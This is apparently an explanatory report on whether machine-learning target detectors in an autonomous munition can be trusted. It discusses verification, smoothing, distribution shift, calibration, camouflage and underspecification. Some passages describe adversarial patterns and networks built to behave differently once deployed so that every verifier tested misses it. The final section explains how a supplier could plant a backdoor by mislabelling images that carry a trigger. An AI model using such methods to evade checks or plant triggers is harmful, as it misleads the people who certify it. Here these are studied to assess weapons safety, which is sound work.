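|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice obeys ten rules | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives pixel changes of 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
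| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished. Three tools can now solve all of them within two minutes per problem. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the winner solved every problem on the largest network but only about three-fifths of those on the tiny transformers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result deserves caution. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the remaining set might not expose a false proof.

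The test closest to the munition used a simplified object detector. The detector took 52-by-52-pixel images, and the property to be proved was that at least one box would still identify the same object after small pixel changes. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. For the munition, such a proof would show that if the detector finds a tank in one photograph, it will also find it in nearly identical ones. Ruling out that the detector wrongly marks a van elsewhere in the picture would require proving a separate property.

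Results for traffic signs were worse. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet the winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any. A network can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on many of them after small changes.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this tends to make the network less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the correct label stable for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An official who demanded proofs over larger changes might get a munition that makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

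Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave no such answers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. An official would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

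### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can change before the label of this smoothed classifier could change. In a simple form, the safe distance is

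*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is a lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *R* is the upper limit on the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies of the van "civilian". The rule for clean trials gives *p* ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence, so *R* is about 1.4. A change within this limit could shift every pixel in the 100 by 100 patch by about three and a half grey levels, or turn a single pixel from black to white.

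The guarantee is probabilistic because the software estimates *p* from a sample. At 95% confidence, the procedure has up to a 5% chance of certifying too large a distance for a given image, though additional noisy copies can make that chance much smaller. Because a computer generates the noise, the 1,000 draws can be independent by design, which is difficult to achieve in field trials, but all 1,000 copies show the same van.

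Smoothing could certify large image classifiers before other methods could. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49% of test images. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, a change of 0.5 is about a third of one grey level per value. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several results suggesting an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

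The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the munition would have to run that version in flight. With 1,000 copies per image and 25 images a second, the network would run 25,000 times a second for one object. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time required as the method's main weakness.

A stable label can also be wrong, so someone still has to establish that the label on the original image is correct. If the detector mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, a proof may show that it makes the same error on every nearby image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses smoothing certificates to measure the region around a deceptive input in which the classifier is certified to keep giving the wrong label.

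### The images nobody can specify

An engineer can define "at most two grey levels per pixel" exactly, but she can't define "all images of a civilian truck" that way, just as programmers couldn't write a simple rule for recognising a tank.

Small pixel changes poorly represent the changes that occur in real video. If the camera moves slightly, the edge of a dark truck may shift by one pixel against a pale road, and the pixels along that edge could change by 100 grey levels. A proof that allows changes of only two grey levels would not cover that next frame. Proofs for 1,000 photographs cover only those photographs and small variations of each, so extending the result to other trucks again requires statistical inference, as in a trial.

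Some researchers reply by verifying the network together with a second network that generates images. In one competition test, described by Ladner and colleagues, the generator produced a camera view of a vehicle ahead from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that varied the surroundings. Another network estimated the distance from that image, and the tools had to prove or disprove that the estimate stayed close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12. A similar test joined a generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Several tools solved all 60 of its problems, and 59 of the properties held.

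This approach can cover large changes in appearance while the verifier searches over only a few input variables. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Four variables cannot represent every road, load and kind of weather, and nobody has proved that a real truck's image lies in the generator's range. Testers would have to compare generated images with real ones, as they would for any simulator. The approach does give them a definite assumption to test, which they would not have if the proof were meant to cover "all images of a civilian truck".

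Others use physical models. The MetaRoom test began with a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes, from which software calculated how each pixel would change as the camera moved or turned. The best tools proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. However, the movements were typically only 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A munition flying at 30 metres a second travels 0.01 millimetres in a third of a microsecond. If each proof covered 0.01 millimetres on either side of a point, it would take 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of travel along a single line in one scene under one set of lighting conditions.

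The objection therefore still holds for the munition's detector. The replies show that proofs can cover more than arbitrary pixel changes when a few known quantities determine the image, but an image of a road in a war zone depends on far too many. Proof is better suited to components like the ACAS Xu networks, whose inputs are a few measured numbers with known limits. For the detector, proof can find failures and rule out some kinds of instability, but it can't replace the tests on real vehicles that measured the 2% false-positive rate.

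### From the proof to the chip

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the chip in the munition rounds its numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in a common number format. With rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may change their order from one run to the next.

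Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier's own rounding errors can also invalidate its results. They found inputs that broke robustness claims a verifier had certified. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that Reluplex did not guarantee soundness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. Even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding can prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic that the deployed network lacks. Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved well in exact arithmetic but, when deployed, changed their answers if they detected a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to catch this.

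Those networks were deliberately malicious. In an ordinary network, rounding would more likely matter only when a score is very close to the threshold, so a proof that succeeds by a wide margin is more reassuring than one that barely succeeds. An official who cannot rule out a dishonest supplier needs more than a wide margin. She could require fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as a way to keep rounding errors within known bounds, and a verifier that models the munition's actual calculations. Otherwise, changing the chip or its software could invalidate the proof even if the weights stayed the same.

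### Neuron coverage and interpretability

Neuron coverage is intended as a neural-network counterpart to the code coverage used in aviation. It usually means the share of hidden units that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. A high figure may mean little. In the small network, the input (0.6, 0.2) makes both hidden units positive, so one test achieves 100% coverage. Yet the score at (0.2, 0.9) is −0.6, which a tester could not learn from the coverage figure.

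A stricter measure could count combinations of active and inactive units. The small network has four, which testers could cover easily, but a network with 300 units could have 2^300. Even if testers covered every combination, they would have tried only some of the many inputs that produce each one. Low coverage can still be a useful hint that the test images lack variety. An official judging whether a trial was adequate would learn more from a list of the vehicles, places and weather it included.

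Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network responds to and how its internal calculations produce the output. A heat map shows which pixels most affect a score. A probe is a small model trained to detect a feature, such as caterpillar tracks, from the values of hidden units. In an intervention, researchers change part of the image or some of those values and observe what happens to the output.

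Suppose the developer suspects that the munition's detector relies on churned mud to recognize tanks. She takes 500 images of tanks and replaces the mud with tarmac. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 70%, and a similar edit that leaves the mud in place has little effect, she has good evidence that the detector depends on mud. She can then collect pictures of tanks on roads and of tractors in muddy fields, and the official can exclude paved areas from the operating envelope until a new trial shows that the problem is gone.

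A reassuring finding is harder to interpret. A heat map centred on a tank does not show whether the detector responds to the turret or the green paint. A probe may show that a hidden layer contains information about the tank's tracks, but later layers may not use it. Even if none of these methods finds a bad dependency, there may be one that nobody thought to look for.

Buchan wanted a technical explanation as well as a good record. Interpretability can supply part of that explanation when the munition moves to a new area. If interventions show that the score depends mainly on the turret and tracks and hardly on the background, the official has some reason to expect the detector to work on a different kind of ground. The official should still ask for a trial there, because the explanation may be incomplete and gives little information about how often the detector will make errors.

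## Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

The munition's detector can perform much worse in a new place, even with the same weights, because the images it receives there may differ from those engineers used to train and test it. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift. Snow, a new camera or a lower flying height can cause one, and so can an enemy who repaints his lorries.

### Why a tested rate may not carry over

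Training adjusts the weights until the detector does well on the training pictures, but very different sets of weights may do equally well on them. A toy detector with only two features shows the problem. Let *t* be 1 if a vehicle has a turret-like shape and *m* be 1 if there are fresh track marks around it, and let each be 0 otherwise. Two developers might end up with

detector A: *z* = 3*t* + 4*m* − 3.5

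detector B: *z* = 6*t* + *m* − 3.5

At a summer firing range, the tanks churn up mud while the civilian vehicles stay on tarmac. Both detectors give every tank a *z* of 3.5 (a score of 0.97) and every civilian vehicle a *z* of −3.5 (a score of 0.03). Testers could not tell the detectors apart in any trial at that range, however many vehicles they used.

When it snows, a delivery van leaves tracks, just as a tank does. *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone pilot who says that tracks "stand out sharply in the snow". Detector A now gives the van a score of 0.62, while detector B gives it 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, detector A marks the van and would miss a tank on a clean road, which it scores at only 0.38.

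A real network has far more features than this, and its developers usually can't name them, so they can't tell from the weights which kind of detector they have. Clearer images do not necessarily help either. Wojazer and Vermaak report that cold weather iced up drone cameras but also made body heat easier to see on thermal ones. A detector trained on summer thermal images could do badly in winter, even though a person would find the winter images easier to interpret.

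A change in the mix of vehicles alters only the detector's precision, but if the vehicles or the ground look different, the detection and false-positive rates can change too. The pictures can also stay the same while their meaning changes. If the enemy starts to carry ammunition in delivery vans, the detector will give the vans the same scores as before, but some of the vehicles it leaves unmarked will now be military objectives. More pictures of vans would not fix this, because the vans carrying ammunition look the same as the others.

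### What a rare condition does to the average

Suppose the munition's false-positive rate is 2% for the 90% of civilian vehicles that it meets in familiar conditions, and 20% for the 10% that it meets in snow. The overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%

Snow accounts for only a tenth of the vehicles but about 53% of the wrong marks. Testers who worked only in summer would report an error rate of 2%, which is too low, and a larger summer trial would make them more confident in that figure. The overall rate also depends on the climate, and would rise to 7.4% if 30% of the vehicles appeared in snow.

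Even the correct average predicts the result of a single flight poorly, because snow usually covers the whole road or none of it. Over the road with fifty civilian vehicles, the average is 1.9 wrong marks, but a commander should expect one on an ordinary day and ten on a snowy one. Where one vehicle in 50 is military, precision would fall from 49% to about 9% in snow, assuming the detector still caught 95% of the tanks. The commander therefore needs a separate error rate for each condition in the operating envelope.

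### Evidence from military systems

The best-known military example is a US Air Force experiment described in 2021 in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first had an experimental target-recognition program search for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. They then had it search for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its stated confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

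This result comes from a general's remark, not a published trial, and Simpson gave no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change made performance worse. Air Force Times, a US military newspaper, wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". That goes further than Defense One's account, which describes a test with a second sensor, not use in the field.

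Project Maven, a US programme, began in 2017 by searching drone video for objects and later added satellite images. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. An official could not work out from the 60% figure how many civilian vehicles such a system would mark.

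Bad weather can lower accuracy for two reasons, and the figures do not separate them. Fog removes information from the image, so no amount of training would let anyone identify the object. Snow may leave the object visible but make the scene unlike the training images, a problem that more training data can correct. A human score on the same bad-weather images would help distinguish the two, but the 84% human score is an overall figure.

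In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, Kraus (2026) says that more than half of the project's early detections in Somalia were wrong. This figure describes precision, so it may reflect a shortage of targets as well as a poor model. Where one vehicle in 50 is military, slightly more than half of the detections from the munition's detector would also be wrong, even with its 2% false-positive rate. Kraus adds that during one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

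Maven faced a harder test in Ukraine. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts that in 2020, soldiers in North Carolina watched the software scan satellite images and pick out a decommissioned tank. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) say that when Russia invaded Ukraine in the winter of 2022, the early models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says the algorithms also struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. It reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that more than 1,500 algorithms were cut to about two dozen for use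 in Ukraine.

The retraining seems to have helped. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. But that count does not show how many were correct. The episode is better evidence that staff can repair a model after conditions change than that the repaired model was accurate.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar experience among Ukrainian developers. A volunteer team, later called Avengers, trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. The models became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and their vehicles stopped moving freely along roads. The team switched to drone footage, in which the angles, resolutions and object sizes were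 all different. It also built a separate validation set that includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

The Avengers found that several small models, each made for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. But each small model covers a narrower range of conditions, so somebody has to make sure the right one is running.

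Reports from 2025 and 2026 do not suggest that the problem has gone away. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine vision could lock on to a moving target but could not independently distinguish targets. An analyst interviewed by International Policy Digest said that early forms of AI-enabled autonomy in Ukraine adapt poorly to fast-changing conditions. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that software trained on Ukraine's footage, most of it from cheap analog cameras, can tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

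The same article describes a test in which light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the target car. It also quotes a manufacturer who says that one brigade's drones now hit 80% of their final targets, up from 20%. That result is preliminary and comes from a company with a commercial interest in it. The drones follow an object that a pilot has already selected, so the result gives no false-positive rate for target selection.

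Manson likewise says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones the US has tried it on. Engineers adapted Maven algorithms that had searched satellite images to run on drones, where they sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But she also blames late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone, so distribution shift is at most part of the explanation.

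### Why a wrong score can be high

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the vehicles that score about 0.9 should be armoured. To check this, testers group vehicles by score, compare the average score in each group with the share that are armoured, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The result is the expected calibration error.

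Suppose 400 vehicles score about 0.9 and 360 of them are armoured, while 600 score about 0.1 and 60 of them are armoured. The error is zero because the score in each group matches the share of vehicles that are armoured. If only 100 of the 400 high-scoring vehicles were armoured in a new area, and the other group were unchanged, the gap in the high-scoring group would be 0.65, as in the Air Force experiment, and the overall error would be 0.4 × 0.65, or 0.26.

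A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If half of the vehicles are armoured, a detector that gives every vehicle a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an analyst tell which ones are armoured. Calibration matters because the analyst may treat the score as a probability, and because the rule for setting the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is works only if the score can be treated that way.

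Engineers often use temperature scaling to correct scores that are too extreme. This method divides *z* by a fixed number *T* before converting it into a score. With *T* = 2, the tank's *z* of 3.5 becomes 1.75 and its score falls from 0.97 to 0.85. Engineers choose *T* using labelled pictures, so that value is right only for conditions like those in the pictures.

Temperature scaling could not have fixed an error like the Air Force's in the munition. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a positive *z*, which stays positive when divided by any positive *T*, so the score would stay above 0.5 when it should be 0.25. Engineers could also subtract a constant from *z*, but they would need labelled pictures from the new conditions to choose it.

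Unfamiliar objects can get high scores because *z* measures how strongly the features indicate "armoured" and contains no term for how familiar the object is. Suppose a piece of farm machinery unlike anything in the training data triggers both features in the toy detector twice as strongly as any tank in the training set, so that *t* and *m* are both 2. Detector A then gives it a *z* of 10.5 and a score of 0.99997, which is higher than the score of any of those tanks.

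Some networks have to divide a total score of 1 among known categories, even when an object belongs to none of them. If the only categories are "armoured" and "civilian", an empty fuel tank in a field has to receive at least 0.5 for one of them. Adding a "neither" category helps only if the developers can find training pictures that represent the many things that are neither.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

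Since the score does not measure familiarity, engineers try to measure it separately. They call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or population than the training data, as when a new kind of vehicle appears. An out-of-distribution detector rates how unusual each input looks and raises an alarm if the rating exceeds some limit.

The simplest method treats a low score as a sign of unfamiliarity. It would miss the farm machinery, which scores 0.99997. Another method trains several networks separately and checks whether their scores differ. It could raise an alarm for the van in snow, which detectors A and B score at 0.62 and 0.08. But both detectors give the farm machinery the same *z* of 10.5, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring. A third method compares the network's internal features with those of the training pictures. It should detect that (2, 2)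 is far from both (1, 1), where the tanks were, and (0, 0), where the civilian vehicles were.

Comparing features can also fail. If the network never learned a feature that distinguishes an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier, the comparison will rate the two as equally familiar.

Out-of-distribution detection also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) studies whether a learning method can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as it receives more examples. It derives a necessary condition for this guarantee and proves that learning is impossible in several settings that violate the condition. It also finds that the assumptions behind some of these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which learning is possible.

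If an unfamiliar vehicle can produce exactly the same picture as a familiar one, no rule that uses only the picture can always tell them apart. Suppose testers have 100 pictures of each kind of vehicle, and 20 of the unfamiliar ones can each be paired with a different, identical picture of a familiar one. Any rule must give both pictures in a pair the same answer, so it will get one wrong in each pair and make at least 20 mistakes.

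*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detecting unfamiliar data can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. Intuitively, the developer has examples of familiar data and must guess where the familiar region ends, while unfamiliar data may lie just beyond it. The paper distinguishes uniform learnability, where one number of examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Allowing the number to vary turns some of the negative results into positive ones, but not all. Even a positive result of this kind may be little help in planning, because the developer may not know in advance how many examples the case in the field requires.

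A supplier may still be able to build a detector for snow or for a particular new camera, but it should not claim to detect "anything unfamiliar". Testers should ask which unfamiliar conditions the supplier tried.

Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar images usually mix ordinary test images with images from other collections and measure how well a method separates the two. One common measure is the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass when the alarm is set to let 95% of familiar images pass. Another is the chance that the method gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Both results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images are used. A method that separates vehicles from birds may fail to separate one model of lorry from another.

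An alarm's usefulness also depends on how often unfamiliar vehicles appear. Suppose it detects 80% of unfamiliar vehicles and goes off wrongly for 5% of familiar ones. If one vehicle in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 vehicles will produce 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of alarms will be correct. Detecting a change that affects a whole flight is much easier. If a flight encounters fifty vehicles in snow, the same alarm should go off about 40 times, compared with two or three times for fifty familiar vehicles. A runtime monitor could use that difference, but an alarm shows only that the vehicles look unusual. A detector may still work well on them, as Detector B would in snow.

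### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

An enemy may deliberately choose a paint scheme that a detector handles badly, whereas snow falls regardless of the detector's weaknesses. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His estimate covers one company's experience, and camouflage also hides vehicles from people.

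Some disguises seem aimed at software. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reported in 2026 that Russian forces were painting lorries with bold stripes as Ukrainian drones attacked supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the stripes push the lorries out of distribution, although a person can easily see through the disguise. Russian aircraft had earlier appeared with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying such an aircraft as a plane.

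These are expert opinions, and nobody in the report measured how much the stripes reduced detection. The stripes may have done little against Ukraine's drones in particular. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, would say only that both sides keep adapting and that a person always authorises a strike.

Camouflage mainly causes missed targets, but the response to it can put civilians at risk. A force that misses too many striped lorries may lower the detector's threshold. In the earlier example, a lower threshold raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 6%, so the detector would wrongly mark three times as many civilian vehicles to find the missed lorries. Retraining can also lead the detector to mark civilian vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not learn to mark school buses.

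Decoys are meant to attract attacks. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. An inflatable tank is neither an armoured vehicle nor a civilian one, so it is unclear how the munition's requirement applies to it. If testers leave decoys out, the measured false-positive rate will not cover attacks on them. The munition could waste its only warhead on a decoy, and if the decoy stood near a house, the strike could kill people without any military gain. Testers should report a separate rate for decoys.

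An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. In a digital image, the change may be too small for a person to notice. A physical pattern has to keep working through a real camera as distance, angle and light vary. Researchers have misled detectors outside the laboratory with printed or painted patterns, but the effect usually weakens when the distance, angle or light differs from what the designers expected.

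As with false positives, the unit of measurement matters. A study might report that a pattern hides a vehicle in 80% of frames. If errors were independent between frames, the detector would still almost certainly find the vehicle at least once in ten seconds of video, but a tracker that needed ten detections in a row before following the vehicle would almost never do so. Errors in fact cluster, so neither result would be exact, and an official should ask how often the whole system, including its tracker, missed the vehicle during an approach.

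Developers can defend against patterns by adding altered images to the training data, or by trying to find and remove the suspicious part of a picture. These defences often work well against the patterns developers used to build them, but have a much poorer record against opponents who know the defence and design around it. Training a network to resist patterns can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images, as happened with the networks trained to make proofs easier.

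### An opponent who adapts

For a measured error rate to hold in the field, the appearance of vehicles there must also not depend on the detector's weaknesses. This condition fails when an opponent learns from each attack. If his striped lorries survive and his green ones are destroyed, he will paint stripes on more lorries.

Suppose testers try a vehicle detector against ten kinds of camouflage, using each equally often. The detector misses 5% of vehicles under nine of them and 50% under the tenth, so its average miss rate is 9.5%. An opponent who discovers the tenth can use it on every vehicle, which raises the miss rate to 50%. More trials with the same mixture would only estimate the 9.5% more precisely. The worst rate among the ten is a better guide, but the opponent may find a kind that the testers never tried.

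Humphreys expects each paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of new images. The enemy can then change the paint again. As one indication of how long retraining takes, CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone before it can train the software to recognise it.

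If updating the munition's detector also took a week, and the enemy repainted its vehicles every four weeks, the detector might miss 50% of vehicles in the first week and 5% in the other three, or about 16% on average. If the enemy repainted them every week, the miss rate would stay at 50%. Each update would also produce a new model whose false-positive rate nobody had yet measured.

The opponent also has limits. He may not know why an attack failed, and repainting a whole fleet takes time. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) suggests that a false signature may work the first time a system encounters it, but that software trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, and he describes the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, "not an observed result".

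Trials can still be useful against an adaptive enemy. The 2% false-positive rate on civilian vehicles may be more stable than the detection rate, since most civilian drivers are not trying to deceive the detector. But an enemy who disguises military lorries as civilian ones gives developers a reason to make the detector less selective. The enemy might also welcome strikes on civilians if it can blame the other side.

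### Whether people and older sensors do better

Defenders of learned components can fairly reply that every sensor can be deceived. Maurin describes Russian decoy drones made of foam or wood, which carry a lens that reflects enough radar to make them resemble armed drones. According to media reports, they made up half of the drones in some attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so the decoys are worth launching even if they don't exploit a weakness in a neural network.

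In some situations, people are no harder to fool than learned components. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in a nearby trench. Two minutes later, two Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check, which revealed who held the position.

Outdated information can also cause errors in conventional targeting. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times cites people briefed on preliminary findings who said the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed human error, not AI, but the Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared.

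These cases suggest that the munition's detector should be judged against the gunner, analyst or radar that would otherwise do the job, rather than required to be impossible to deceive. But the risks are not necessarily equal. A commander knows in advance that anything returning a signal similar to the target's will fool a simple radar seeker, so she can keep the weapon away from such objects. She has no comparable description of what will fool the detector. Every munition also runs the same weights, so a paint scheme that defeats one will probably defeat them all, whereas twenty gunners may not all make the same mistake.

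The official can test the reply by having a team that knows the detector spend several weeks trying to deceive it with vehicles the developer has not seen. Testers should then show the same vehicles to analysts and record misses and wrong marks separately for each disguise. As with any search for failures, they should keep these results out of the ordinary error rate.

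## Properties that tests of behaviour do not reveal

A team that spends weeks trying to deceive the munition's detector is testing one set of weights. If the developer retrained the detector on the same images, the new version might pass every earlier trial and still be fooled by different disguises. A detector may also rely on a clue that is present in the test images but missing in the field, or contain a supplier-planted fault that only a secret trigger activates. Repeating the same trial with more vehicles would not reveal these problems.

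### Equally good networks that differ in use

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on pictures like the training pictures but behave differently on others. Detectors A and B are a simple example, because nobody could tell them apart at the summer firing range but they disagreed about a van in the snow. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. The seed can therefore determine which of the equally good networks the developer gets, even though it is unrelated to the task of recognising tanks.

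D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much such choices matter. They trained 50 copies of a common image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger network already trained on another collection of pictures, varying only the random choices in the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary pictures, heavily distorted pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

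| Test pictures | 50 smaller networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores of the 50 copies followed a bell curve, the best and worst would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary pictures and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones. Networks with similar average scores could also disagree on many pictures. For the same 113 categories, two of the smaller networks gave different answers on about 25% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

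In this experiment, pixelation had a much larger effect than the seed. It lowered the average small network's score by 56 points, far more than the difference between copies, and the copies scored almost the same when the brightness changed. But the differences between copies matter for approval, because they mean that a trial result applies only to the set of weights tested and not to the method that produced it. A retrained copy is therefore an untested detector, even if the supplier built it "in the same way".

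D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that detect diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies of a network and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types in the training data but clearly differed in calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

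The munition's developer can use this by training several detectors and running them on video from a new area. Whenever two detectors disagree about whether to mark a vehicle, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 8% of vehicles, their error rates add up to at least 8%, so they average at least 4%. She can learn this without labelling any vehicles. She could also keep whichever detector does best on difficult pictures. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, since many networks do equally well on them. Testers would then need new difficult pictures to measure the chosen detector.

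### Shortcuts

Two detectors can also agree because both rely on the same clue, one that goes with the right answer in the available data but has no dependable connection with it. This is called shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case that Winkler and others published in 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had used the ink to draw marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

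Suppose doctors had inked 80% of the cancerous lesions and 5% of the harmless ones, and the test set contained equal numbers of each. A network that classified lesions only by whether they were inked would be right 87.5% of the time. On unmarked skin it would classify every lesion as harmless, including the cancers. Test pictures from the same clinics would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same ink.

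Military footage could easily contain a similar shortcut. Drone operators zoom in on vehicles they already suspect, so close-ups in archived video may be more likely to carry the label "armoured". The munition's camera might not zoom, or might zoom in on everything. Training more copies of the model would not help much, because the shortcut improves the score on the archive and most copies would probably learn it. This differs from underspecification, where the data do not determine which solution a copy learns, so the copies differ.

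Testers can check whether a component relies on a suspected clue by changing only that clue, as the developer did with churned mud. Someone must first suspect the clue, such as the zoom, so the people who collected the footage should help choose what to check.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a network give an answer an attacker has chosen. Someone who supplies or labels training pictures could plant one by adding photographs of tanks with a yellow square on the roof and labelling them civilian. In the toy detector B, the result might be one extra term:

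*z* = 6*t* + *m* − 3.5 − 10*k*

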